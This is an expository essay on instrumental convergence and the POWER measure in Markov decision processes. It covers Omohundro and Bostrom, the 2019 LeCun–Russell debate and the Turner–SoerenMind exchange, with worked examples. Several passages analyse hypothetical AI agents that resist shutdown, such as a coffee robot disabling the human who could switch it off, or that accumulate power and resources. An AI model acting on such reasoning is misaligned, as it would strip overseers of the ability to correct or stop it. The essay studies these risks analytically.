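# Power and instrumental convergence in Markov decision processes: does optimizing one objective make another harder to optimize?

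## Markov decision processes, goals and the instrumental convergence thesis

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will often find the same means useful, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping options open. It raises the question of how a system built to pursue one objective affects other objectives when it pursues its own hard. For example, a company that buys the last building plots in a town for its warehouses makes it harder to build a school there, even though it has nothing against schools. Whether the town ends up with worse schooling than it would otherwise have had depends on whether anyone was going to build the school.

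Most of the mathematical work on this question since 2019 uses Markov decision processes (MDPs), which are simple models of an agent choosing actions over time. The informal argument that researchers are trying to make precise is about a decade older.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Such systems would try to improve themselves, protect their goals from alteration and themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

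Omohundro's example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk he gave on the paper in March 2008, was a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess if someone turns it off, so its goal gives it a reason to prevent that, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. The same reasoning applies to the other drives. More matter and energy would help with almost any goal, including chess, and a robot whose goal had changed would no longer work towards chess. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reduced the argument to the inference about the off switch.

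The argument requires the robot to pursue its goal fairly consistently. Omohundro expected this because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, spending time and fuel without ending up better off by their own standards. He thought a system able to inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove such inconsistencies, and would end up behaving as if it maximized a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number according to how desirable it is.

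The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its name and standard wording. He distinguished the final goals an agent values for their own sake from the instrumental goals it values as means. His instrumental convergence thesis is that there are several instrumental values whose attainment "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in many situations. He took this to imply that such values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Bostrom was wary of the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. People do not have a drive to file their tax returns, though filing them helps with nearly everything else they want to do.

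Bostrom paired the instrumental convergence thesis with the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If that is right, we can infer little about a machine's goals from its intelligence, and convergence is attractive because it lets us make some predictions anyway. Bostrom qualified these predictions. The case for self-preservation applies to an agent whose goal extends some way into the future. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy. And an agent may sometimes benefit from changing its own final goals, such as to make a promise that others can trust.

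Neither author said much about power itself. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that later writers made power central. He adds that many, if not all, of the proposed convergent goals are forms of power, because an agent that survives, has resources and knows a lot is better able to achieve its goals, whatever they are.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates two claims in Bostrom's sentence. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit, which Bostrom infers from it, is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Goal Pursuit is harder to establish because agents have more than one goal. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his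 own aims, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

This seems logically correct. A defender of Omohundro can reply that a scruple against robbery counteracts a drive, so the original claim already allowed for it. But how often the drive prevails then depends on how common and how strong the counteracting goals are, and neither Omohundro's argument nor Bostrom's gives a way to measure that.

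### States, rewards and policies

An MDP specifies the world and the goal separately, so we can hold one fixed and vary the other. The definitions here follow *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which most later theorems on the subject build on.

The world consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A terminal state is one the agent can never leave, because every action leads back to it. Modellers often use a terminal state to represent shutdown.

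The goal is a reward function, R, which gives each state a number. The agent collects that number at every time step it spends in the state. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. To compare policies one needs to know how much later rewards count, and the discount rate γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1, settles that. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as the same reward now, a reward two steps away γ² times as much, and so on. The value of following policy π from state s is the expected discounted total:

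V(π, s) = expected value of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, where s₀ = s

The optimal value of a state s, written V\*(s), is the largest value that any policy achieves starting from s. An optimal policy achieves this value from every state. At least one optimal policy always exists, and there may be several. When γ = 1, the sum of rewards can grow without limit, so Turner and colleagues define optimal policies for that case by letting γ approach 1.

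The waiting game is a small example of a Markov decision process. The agent begins at *start* and can go to *candy*, which is terminal, or to *wait*. From *wait* it can go to *chocolate* or *hug*, both terminal. Moves always succeed. A reward function gives the agent a goal. One such function assigns 0 to *start* and *wait*, 0.6 to *candy*, 1 to *chocolate* and 0.3 to *hug*.

The game is easiest to solve backwards. An agent in *chocolate* collects 1 at every step, which is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Similarly, *candy* is worth 0.6/(1 − γ) and *hug* is worth 0.3/(1 − γ). At *wait* the agent collects nothing, then moves to *chocolate*, the better of its two options, so *wait* is worth γ/(1 − γ). At *start* the agent compares *candy* with *wait*. The optimal values are as follows.

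| State | Reward | Optimal value at γ = 0.1 | Optimal value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0.07 | 8.1 |
| candy | 0.6 | 0.67 | 6 |
| wait | 0 | 0.11 | 9 |
| chocolate | 1 | 1.11 | 10 |
| hug | 0.3 | 0.33 | 3 |

With γ = 0.1 the agent is short-sighted: *candy* has a value of 0.67 and *wait* 0.11, so the optimal policy takes the candy. With γ = 0.9 the values are 6 and 9, so the optimal policy waits and then takes the chocolate. The switch comes at γ = 0.6, where the chocolate, delayed by one step, is worth exactly as much as the candy.

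The farsighted agent goes to *wait* even though *wait* carries no reward, so its value is purely instrumental in Bostrom's sense. But this depends on the reward function, because going to *wait* keeps two endings open, and for some goals neither is the best outcome. If the rewards for *candy* and *chocolate* are swapped, so that candy gives 1 and chocolate 0.6, the optimal policy goes for the candy at every discount rate above 0, since 0.6γ never reaches 1.

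Thorstad distinguishes between a course of action helping an agent achieve its goals (Goal Realization) and the agent actually taking it (Goal Pursuit). In this setting, an agent that follows an optimal policy takes the course that best serves its reward function by definition. Thorstad's scruples about robbery would be part of that function, as low rewards for states in which he has robbed a bank. The gap between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit then becomes two questions outside the model: which reward functions agents will have, and whether real systems behave anything like optimal policies.

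### The 2019 debate

A public dispute made the lack of a formal account conspicuous. In September 2019, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in *Scientific American*. They argued that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate, and that humans have both because of how their ancestors evolved. In their view, AI systems have no survival instinct because they did not go through natural selection, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

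This does not answer Omohundro's argument, which never relied on an instinct. Critics pointed that out in a Facebook thread that followed, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, stated the objection as an MDP in which the agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human in the model has some probability, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell wrote that the optimal policy presses the button, even though the model includes no hatred or desire for power.

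Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human switches the agent off before it arrives with probability p. Ignoring the button is worth 1 − p and pressing it first is worth 1, so pressing is better for any p above zero. This assumes that pressing has no downside, and Russell mentioned none. If pressing delays the coffee by one step, it is worth only γ by comparison, and the agent presses only when γ is greater than 1 − p. With a shutdown risk of one in a hundred, γ has to exceed 0.99. So "however small" is right if the agent does not discount or the button takes no time to press, but otherwise needs qualifying.

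LeCun replied that the robot has no more reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, which fits Bostrom's condition that the goal extend into the future. He also argued that people would put safeguard terms into the objective and add new ones when something unforeseen went wrong. The machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, and a second machine specialised in stopping it would beat it given similar computing resources. He compared building a superintelligent machine without safeguards to building a car without brakes. LeCun's replies don't refute Russell's mathematics, but in them he denies that anyone would build the machine it describes.

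Zador challenged the mathematics, or at least its relevance. He argued that killing humans invites retaliation, so it is a risky way for a robot of limited power to secure the coffee. A robot of unlimited power would have endless other ways, such as putting a force field around its off switch. He thought the scenarios in which killing all humans is optimal were probably close to "a set of measure 0", meaning a negligible share. Russell answered that he had only said what was optimal in the MDP he had defined, and that a robot that stops anyone from ever switching it off is also undesirable. The second answer is stronger, because Zador's force field is itself a way for the robot to keep control.

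The thread also discussed objectives that people have already got wrong. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become a worse guide to what people care about once somebody optimizes it. Clicks may track readers' interest well enough until a site selects its content for clicks, and then headlines that attract clicks but interest nobody start to crowd out the rest. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximizing clickthroughs several years earlier, and he considered it routine to correct an objective when bad side effects appear. Russell took this as proof that capable people do put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning researcher who moderated much of the exchange, worried that as systems grow more powerful, mistakes will do more harm and leave less time to correct them.

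Russell's and Zador's claims were largely compatible. Russell had shown that there is an environment and a goal for which disabling the human is optimal. Zador was guessing how often that would be so across the environments and goals that might actually come up. Neither Russell's example nor Zador's guess could settle how often it is so. Alexander Turner, who led the work on *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made much the same diagnosis in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*. He argued that the participants should have been debating the probability that seeking power is optimal, or that a system learns to seek it, in a fixed environment and given some beliefs about which objective the agent may have.

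Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published an earlier formal model in 2016. As Tarsney points out, it assumes a world divided into regions, with particular rules for how resources move between them and generate more resources, so a sceptic could fairly object that convergence on resources was built into the model. Turner and colleagues assumed no resources. They counted any assignment of numbers to states as a goal, and defined a measure of power, written POWER, as a normalised average of the best an agent can do from a state over many such goals. They looked for conditions on the environment under which most goals favour keeping options open.

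## What it means for an objective to become harder to optimize or to fall

The theorems of Turner and colleagues concern what an agent's own goal favours, not what happens to other objectives when the agent acts on that goal. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a 2019 blog post that explains their paper less formally, Turner noted that the results do not prove that seeking POWER is bad for other agents in the environment. He still hoped they would help explain why a slightly wrong objective could lead to catastrophe. Goodhart's law alone does not explain this, he wrote, since optimizing a poor measure might merely give less than ideal results.

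### The exchange under Turner's post

Let Y be what we care about and X a proxy that an agent optimizes in its place. In a comment under the post (also in *All of SoerenMind's Comments + Replies*), the user SoerenMind wrote that Goodhart's law covers only the claim that optimizing X breaks its correlation with Y, whereas people usually mean that Y will actively decrease. SoerenMind read Turner's paper as supporting an "intermediate version", that optimizing X makes Y harder to optimize. We can call the intermediate version the weak claim, and the version in which Y decreases the strong claim.

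Suppose a news site selects its articles for clicks, and its clicks double while readers stay exactly as interested as they were. The correlation between clicks and interest has broken down, but interest has not fallen. If the site has also dismissed the reporters who wrote its best articles, a new editor would find it harder to interest readers, as the weak claim predicts. The strong claim is true only if readers are now less interested than they would otherwise have been.

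SoerenMind is very probably Sören Mindermann, a machine learning researcher who studied for his doctorate at Oxford. SoerenMind posted *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* with Richard Ngo, and announced a paper in *Science* on interventions against COVID-19. Upcarta's volunteer-maintained profile, *Sören Mindermann*, lists papers on both subjects under his name.

SoerenMind concluded that the weak claim was true and the strong claim false, and asked whether Turner agreed. Turner at first disagreed, replying that if Y stands for human values, then Y both decreases and becomes harder for us to optimize, because the agent takes power and resources from us. Otherwise, he argued, we would expect only "evil" objectives to cause catastrophes.

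SoerenMind then specified that Y was supposed to decrease relative to a world in which nobody optimizes either X or Y. Turner did not see why the strong claim would fail against that baseline either, so SoerenMind gave an example in which X is the number of paperclips and Y is something arbitrary, such as the ratio of bicycles on the moon to flying horses. Optimizing X should be as likely to raise Y as to lower it, because if it tended to lower Y, it would tend to raise 1 − Y, which is just as arbitrary. SoerenMind added that the number of happy people is different, because the world is already set up to keep that number high and a misaligned agent could disturb this setup.

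This persuaded Turner that Y does not always decrease, but he maintained that it should generally become harder for us to optimize. He described the distinction as one between "a utility decrease and an attainable utility decrease". The general claim was his judgement about the world, since he had not proved anything about people who share an environment with the agent.

### Both claims in symbols

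Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), equates attainable utility with the optimal value function for a reward function, which is the value someone could achieve from the current state by pursuing that objective perfectly. In a footnote to the 2019 post, Turner had used the term more loosely, for how well an agent will do at getting what it wants given its actual behavior, and treated the optimal value as an idealized version. The optimal value is easier to work with because it needs no model of how competently people would pursue the objective, but it overstates what they could achieve.

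Let V(π, s; Y) be the value of policy π from state s when Y supplies the rewards, and let V\*(s; Y) be the optimal value. To keep the numbers readable, we multiply every value by 1 − γ, which turns the discounted total into a weighted average of the rewards. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1, the values do too.

Now let π be an optimal policy for X, and let β be the baseline, a policy that describes what would happen otherwise. Both start from the state s₀. After some number of steps π has led to a state u and β to a state w. If chance plays a part in the transitions, u and w are random, so the weak claim compares averages, which E denotes:

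Weak claim: E V\*(u; Y) < E V\*(w; Y)

Strong claim: V(π, s₀; Y) < V(β, s₀; Y)

Both inequalities have meaning only for a specific choice of X, Y and β. The weak claim also requires specifying who starts to pursue Y and when. In a model with one agent, V\*(u; Y) is the value available to a person who takes over the agent's position, with all the actions the agent had.

Whether an objective becomes harder to optimize depends on who is trying to optimize it. Suppose a company buys the last building plots in a town. If the town then took over the company, it would own every plot and could build a school wherever it liked, so the purchases would have made the school easier to build. A town council that remains outside the company has nowhere to build it. When Turner said that Y becomes harder "for us" to optimize, he meant people in the council's position, and representing them separately from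 the agent requires a model with a second agent.

The weak claim can be true while the strong claim is false, as the three-outcome example below shows. The reverse is also possible. Suppose a council stops spending on its schools for ten years and saves the money. Pupils learn less during those years than they otherwise would have, so actual Y falls. But at the end the council can afford better schools than before, so attainable Y rises.

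The weak claim implies the strong one for the remaining future if optimizing X lowers the attainable utility of Y far enough. From any state, the actual value of Y cannot exceed its attainable utility, which is by definition the most that any policy achieves. So if optimizing X pushes attainable utility below what the baseline would have delivered from then on, Y itself must be lower from then on. How far attainable utility has to fall depends on how well the baseline was doing.

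### The symmetry argument

SoerenMind's argument about 1 − Y is short enough to write out. Let D(Y) be the change in Y that results from optimizing X:

D(Y) = V(π, s₀; Y) − V(β, s₀; Y)

Because values are weighted averages of rewards, the value of 1 − Y under any policy is 1 minus the value of Y, so D(1 − Y) = −D(Y). For example, if optimizing X lowers Y by 0.2, it raises 1 − Y by 0.2. Suppose we do not know which objective Y is, and we consider each candidate as likely as its mirror image, 1 − Y. Then the changes cancel in pairs, so the average of D(Y) is zero, and a fall of any given size is as likely as a rise of that size.

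The conclusion holds in any environment and however hard the agent optimizes X, but it needs two assumptions. First, Y must be unrelated to X, in the sense that learning X does not make Y more likely than 1 − Y. A proxy violates this assumption because people choose it for its relation to the true objective, so separate theorems are needed to tell when optimizing a proxy makes the true objective fall. Second, the baseline β must not depend on Y. If the baseline is a world in which people work to keep Y high, the matching baseline for 1 − Y is a world in which they work to keep Y low. D(Y) and D(1 − Y) are then measured against different baselines, so they need not cancel.

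The ratio of moon bicycles to flying horses is an awkward illustration because there are none of either, so the ratio is zero divided by zero, and a count of zero cannot fall. If an agent turns all available metal into paperclips, the number of bicycles on Earth will certainly fall. The argument is only that someone who wanted as few bicycles as possible would gain as much as a bicycle enthusiast would lose. It does not imply that each objective has an even chance of rising.

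A sceptic about the symmetry can ask whether real objectives come in pairs like Y and 1 − Y. Plenty of people want houses, food and forests to exist, and very few want them not to. All of these consist of matter that a paperclip maker could use. Forests would grow on a planet without people, where nobody is optimizing for them, and an agent that cleared them for factories would still reduce them. In this case natural processes keep Y high, and the baseline favours Y over 1 − Y just as it would if foresters were at work. The condition that nobody is holding Y up therefore has to rule out natural processes as well as people.

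The same argument does not work against the weak claim. Attainable utility is the value of the best available policy, and the best policy for 1 − Y is the worst one for Y. So the attainable utilities of Y and 1 − Y add up to 1 plus the gap between the highest and lowest values of Y that are still achievable. Losing options can shrink this gap but never widen it, and when the gap shrinks, so does the sum. The bicycle enthusiast and the bicycle hater can both lose, because either might have got their way before and now neither has any influence.

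### Three final outcomes

The smallest example in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* is a version of the waiting game with no option to wait, where the agent chooses directly between candy, chocolate and a hug. Turner used it to calculate how well an agent could do on average across many goals. If we add a second objective, we can also use it to distinguish the weak claim from the strong one.

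Give each outcome an X reward and a Y reward, all of them independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1. Treat the discount rate as close to 1, so that only the final outcome matters. One possible draw looks like this:

| Outcome | X | Y | 1 − Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| candy | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| chocolate | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| hug | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

An agent that optimizes X takes the chocolate, which leaves Y at 0.3. A random choice of outcome would have given Y an average of 0.57, so in this draw Y has fallen by about 0.27 and 1 − Y has risen by the same amount, from 0.43 to 0.7. Attainable Y has dropped from 0.8 to 0.3. Attainable 1 − Y is still 0.7, because the agent happened to choose the best outcome for 1 − Y.

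Averaging over all possible draws removes the luck of any single draw. Each outcome then has an expected Y of 1/2, so expected Y is 1/2 if one of the three happens without anyone optimizing. An agent that optimizes X picks the outcome with the highest X reward. That reward carries no information about Y, so expected Y is still 1/2, and the strong claim is false against this baseline.

Before anyone chooses an outcome, attainable Y is the largest of the three Y rewards. The probability that all three are below m is m³, so the largest has a mean of 3/4. Once the agent has taken the outcome with the highest X reward, no one can change Y further, and attainable Y is the Y reward of that outcome, which has a mean of 1/2. Optimizing X has therefore reduced attainable Y from 3/4 to 1/2 on average.

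That is an average, and the weak claim does not hold in every draw. In one third of draws, the best outcome for X is also the best for Y, so nothing is lost. In the rest, the loss averages 3/8. The average loss grows with the number of options. With n outcomes, attainable Y falls on average from n/(n + 1) to 1/2, so with 99 outcomes it falls from 0.99 to 0.5. Expected actual Y stays at 1/2 throughout.

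### How the baseline decides the strong claim

Now suppose that without the agent, somebody would have chosen the best outcome for Y. Expected Y would have been 3/4, and optimizing X lowers it to 1/2. The strong claim is now true, even though the agent and the outcomes are the same as before. If somebody would instead have chosen the worst outcome for Y, expected Y would have been 1/4, the mean of the smallest of three such numbers, and the same agent raises it to 1/2.

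| What would have happened otherwise | Expected Y otherwise | Expected Y when the agent optimizes X | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| someone optimizes Y | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| nobody optimizes X or Y | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| someone optimizes 1 − Y | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 |

The number of people with measles is an everyday example of the last row. Health services keep it low, and an agent that disrupted vaccination for unrelated reasons would raise it.

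Turner and SoerenMind therefore disagreed less than they seemed to. Turner took Y to be human values, which people already pursue, so he was comparing the agent's world with something like the first row, while SoerenMind asked about the second. In the first row, actual Y and attainable Y both fall from 3/4 to 1/2. They match because attainable utility at the start is defined as what somebody optimizing Y would achieve, and after an irreversible choice the attainable and actual values are the same. Anyone who assumes this baseline without saying so will find the weak and strong claims hard to tell apart.

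But the strong claim is too easy to satisfy if the baseline is the best possible policy for Y, because Y can then only fall or stay level. A medical system that doubled everybody's healthy lifespan would count as lowering health if a better system were possible. It is more useful to compare Y with what people would actually have achieved. Suppose they would have secured the best outcome for Y with probability q and otherwise left it to chance. Expected Y would then have been 1/2 + q/4, and optimizing X lowers it by q/4. The strong claim holds for any q above zero, but the loss is small if people have little control over Y.

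These losses are all mild because a random outcome in this example is two thirds as good for Y as the best of the three. A loss can be catastrophic only if good outcomes are rare. Suppose there are 100 final outcomes, one with a Y of 1 and the rest with a Y of 0, and the X rewards are still independent of Y. An agent that optimizes X has a 1% chance of reaching the good outcome, so expected Y is 0.01. If people would have reached the good outcome by themselves, the agent has reduced expected Y by 99%, even though its objective isn't opposed to Y.

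This supports Turner's remark that an objective does not have to be evil to do great harm. But it assumes that good outcomes are rare and that people were on course for one. If nobody was steering, expected Y would have been 0.01 anyway. The symmetry argument does not apply here because Y and 1 − Y are not interchangeable, since Y is high in only one outcome and 1 − Y is high in the other 99. The strong claim still fails when the comparison is with the unsteered world, because an agent with an unrelated goal picks each outcome as often as chance does.

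### The weak claim needs a baseline too

In the three-outcome game, attainable Y is 3/4 before the choice and 1/2 after it. But if one of the outcomes would have happened anyway, optimizing X does not lower attainable Y, because a random event also rules out the alternatives and leaves attainable Y at 1/2. The loss comes from settling on an outcome, so we can attribute it to the optimization of X only if the choice would otherwise have stayed open.

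Research on side effects had already faced this problem. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a method for limiting the damage when designers give an agent the wrong reward function. The method penalizes the agent for changing how well it could optimize a set of auxiliary reward functions, which are goals other than its main one. The rationale is that an agent that can still pursue many other goals can probably still pursue the correct one.

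Calculating the penalty requires a baseline against which to measure change. The starting-state baseline is the state in which the agent began, and it suits a world that people have already arranged as they want it. The inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, and it is appropriate if processes already under way will produce what people want. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent compares acting with doing nothing at each step, which allows for people who keep responding to what it does.

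The choice of baseline affects behaviour. Suppose an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise have broken. Under the inaction baseline, it is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact, so it might collect the reward and then dispose of the vase. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, it is penalized for the rescue only once.

SoerenMind's remark about happy people also relies on such an assumption. Happiness depends on farms, hospitals and water supplies that people run every day. An agent could lower happiness by interfering with that work, even if it left everything that existed at the start untouched. The starting state alone would be a poor baseline for such an objective because it leaves out this ongoing work.

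*Low impact agency* (2023), a review of such methods, writes the penalty for taking action a in state s as a ratio:

penalty = Σᵢ |Q\*ᵢ(s, a) − Q\*ᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ |Q\*ᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here Q\*ᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility of the i-th auxiliary reward function after the agent takes action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. In the three-outcome game, suppose that doing nothing leaves all three outcomes available and there are many auxiliary reward functions with uniform random rewards. The average attainable utility is 3/4 after doing nothing and 1/2 after choosing an outcome, so the penalty is about (3/4 − 1/2)/(3/4), or 1/3.

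If doing nothing instead means that one of the outcomes happens at random, attainable utility averages 1/2 whether the agent acts or does nothing. The penalty is still about 0.39, because the formula measures the size of each change but not its direction, so gains for some objectives do not offset losses for others. A large penalty is therefore not evidence that the weak claim holds on average.

The penalty counts increases as well as decreases because an agent that acquires resources can pursue most auxiliary goals better than before, so penalizing decreases alone would not discourage it from acquiring them. *Low impact agency* points out that an agent that has to keep attainable utilities steady has an incentive not to amass power or improve itself. The method measures attainable utility from the agent's own position. When the agent gains power to pursue X, many other objectives become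 easier for it to achieve, including ones that become harder for other people.

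## Measuring power in a Markov decision process

Attainable utility measures how well an agent could achieve one objective from a given state. If we don't know what an agent wants, or want to say that it has gained power in general, we need a measure that covers many goals. Turner and colleagues start from the philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure, POWER, averages attainable utility over many reward functions and then makes two corrections.

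### The formula, step by step

The starting point is the optimal value V\*(s; R) for a single reward function R. In the waiting game, for example, it was 9 at *wait* for a farsighted agent that liked chocolate best. That number describes the prospects of an agent with those tastes and no others. To cover other goals, we draw R at random from a distribution D and take the average:

average optimal value = E V\*(s; R)

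A common choice for D draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so every state is equally likely to have the highest reward.

This average includes the reward of the present state, which the agent collects whatever it does. Suppose the only exit from *start* led to a dead end, and most goals in D gave *start* a high reward. An agent there would have a high average value but no choices. Turner and colleagues therefore subtract R(s), which leaves only the rewards from the next step on.

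The average also grows without limit as the agent becomes more farsighted. An agent in *candy* has no choices, yet its average value is 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99. After the subtraction, the remaining rewards carry the weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Dividing by this sum gives weights that add up to 1:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s; R) − R(s)]

Multiplying by 1 − γ alone would also stop the growth, but the weights would add up to γ, so for a short-sighted agent every state would score close to 0, however many options the state offered. With the full factor, POWER is the average reward per step an agent can expect from the next step on, if it learns its goal now and pursues it optimally.

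### POWER in the waiting game

Suppose every state in the waiting game, including *start* and *wait*, has an independent uniform reward. An agent in *candy* stays there forever, so its POWER is 1/2 at every discount rate. An agent in *wait* can choose chocolate or a hug, whichever has the higher reward, so its POWER is 2/3.

From *start*, going to *candy* earns the candy reward, c, at every later step. Going to *wait* earns the reward w once and then m, the larger of the chocolate and hug rewards, at every step after that, for a weighted average of (1 − γ)w + γm. POWER at *start* is the mean of the larger of c and this average. When γ is near 0, the next step counts most, so POWER is about 2/3, the mean of the larger of c and w. When γ is near 1, the final outcome counts most, so POWER is about 3/4, the mean of the largest of the candy, chocolate and hug rewards.

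For γ between 0 and 1, POWER is 2/3 + γ²/12, which is 0.69 at γ = 0.5 and 0.73 at γ = 0.9. Since c is uniform, the mean of the larger of c and a fixed number z between 0 and 1 is (1 + z²)/2. Replacing z with (1 − γ)w + γm and averaging over w and m gives the formula for POWER.

These calculations depend on the environment only through the set of *visit distributions* available from a state. A visit distribution lists how often a policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. If the agent starts at *start* and heads for chocolate, the discounted visit counts are 1 for *start*, γ for *wait* and γ²/(1 − γ) for *chocolate*. The policy's value is the sum of each state's count times its reward, and the optimal value is the highest such sum over the available visit distributions. *Start* has three visit distributions, *wait* has two and *candy* has one.

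Turner and colleagues illustrate POWER with three states from a slightly larger environment, again with uniform rewards:

| Where the agent is | What it can do | POWER at γ = 0.5 | POWER at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| terminal state | stay | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| left-hand state | stay, or visit a neighbour that it must leave at once | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| right-hand state | stay, or move to a neighbour where it can also stay | 0.67 | 0.67 |

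The middle row follows from the formula (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). If the neighbour has the higher reward, the agent does best by going back and forth, so it receives that reward only at every other step. When γ is close to 0, the next step matters most, and the agent can choose freely between two states there, so POWER is close to 2/3. As γ approaches 1, the forced returns count for more and POWER falls to 7/12. A higher γ can therefore lower POWER as well as raise it.

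### What POWER depends on

This definition of power-seeking compares the actions an agent could take. One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to a state with more POWER. In the waiting game, waiting seeks more POWER than taking the candy because it leads to a state with POWER 2/3 rather than 1/2. This is true even though a farsighted agent that waits ends up with less POWER than the 3/4 it had at *start*.

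The comparison can also depend on the discount rate. Suppose we add a *queue* to the game, which leads only to a *shop*, where the agent can choose among three final outcomes. Because the agent has no choice until it reaches the shop, the queue's POWER is (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, or 1/2 + γ/4. *Wait* still has a POWER of 2/3. An agent choosing between the two would seek POWER by waiting if γ is below 2/3, and by joining the queue if γ is above it.

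Moves that a very farsighted agent can easily undo have almost no effect on its POWER. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. At γ = 0.99, with rewards between 0 and 1, the gap is at most 0.01.

The distribution of goals matters most. Suppose D contains only one reward function, which gives 1 to the shutdown state and 0 to every other state. The shutdown state and any state one step before it then have a POWER of 1, the maximum, while any state from which the agent cannot reach shutdown has a POWER of 0. If *candy* represents shutdown, taking the candy now seeks more POWER than waiting.

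A state's POWER depends on the distribution over goals, so we can make any state powerful by choosing the right goals. This need not be a fatal problem, because the ordinary idea of power also depends partly on goals. For example, a large sum of money gives little power to a person whose goals money can't help achieve. But it does mean that a POWER value tells us little unless we know which distribution produced it. To say that a state "usually" has more POWER than another, Turner and colleagues compare the two under many distributions, obtained by reassigning the same rewards to different states.

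POWER also assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every goal, which can give odd results. It would be strange to say that you have the power to win the lottery just because some policy picks the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with an astronomical number of actions. In the left state, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. In the right state, one action leads to a third final state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. If rewards are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, a farsighted agent has a POWER of 2/3 in the left state and 3/4 in the right. But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so in practice it can reach only one outcome from the right state, worth 1/2 on average.

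They therefore define a second version of POWER that replaces the optimal policy for each goal with the policy the agent would actually follow. Under this version, the left-hand side is better until the agent discovers the rare actions, and an agent can gain power by learning as well as by moving to a better position. The second version is more realistic, but calculating it requires a model of the agent's abilities as well as a model of the environment.

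### Empowerment

An older measure, *empowerment*, does not depend on goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, partly to explain how an organism or robot might choose sensibly when it has no particular task. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, illustrate the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even when they have no bottle to open, because it adds to what they can do.

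Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes, or in a fully observable environment, which state it ends up in. Formally, it is a channel capacity, a quantity that engineers use for the amount of information a communication line can carry:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is the agent's sequence of actions over n steps, S is the state afterwards, and I(A; S) is their mutual information, the average number of bits that observing S gives about A. The maximum is over all probability distributions over action sequences, so it measures the influence the agent could have, whether or not the agent uses that influence.

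If nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the logarithm (to base 2) of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps. On a large open grid, an agent that can move to a neighbouring square or stay put can reach 61 squares in five steps, so it has 5.9 bits of empowerment. At the end of a long corridor, it can reach only six squares and has 2.6 bits. In the waiting game, an agent at *start* can reach three states in two steps, which gives 1.6 bits. An agent in *candy* has 0 bits, but its POWER is still 1/2 because it can receive reward there without having any influence.

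Turner and colleagues object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of n and ignores the discount rate. In one of their examples, its value depends on whether n is odd or even, so it never settles as n grows. They also describe two environments that differ in how much control the agent has, a difference that empowerment misses. In a version with two middle states and two final states, the agent picks a middle state and then moves to a final one. Each middle state leads to a different final state in the first environment and to both final states in the second.

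Both environments have two possible states after one step and again after two, so empowerment is 1 bit each time and doesn't distinguish them. But an agent may prefer the left middle state and the right final state, and it can visit both only in the second environment. At γ = 0.5, POWER with uniform rewards is 0.62 in the first environment and 0.67 in the second.

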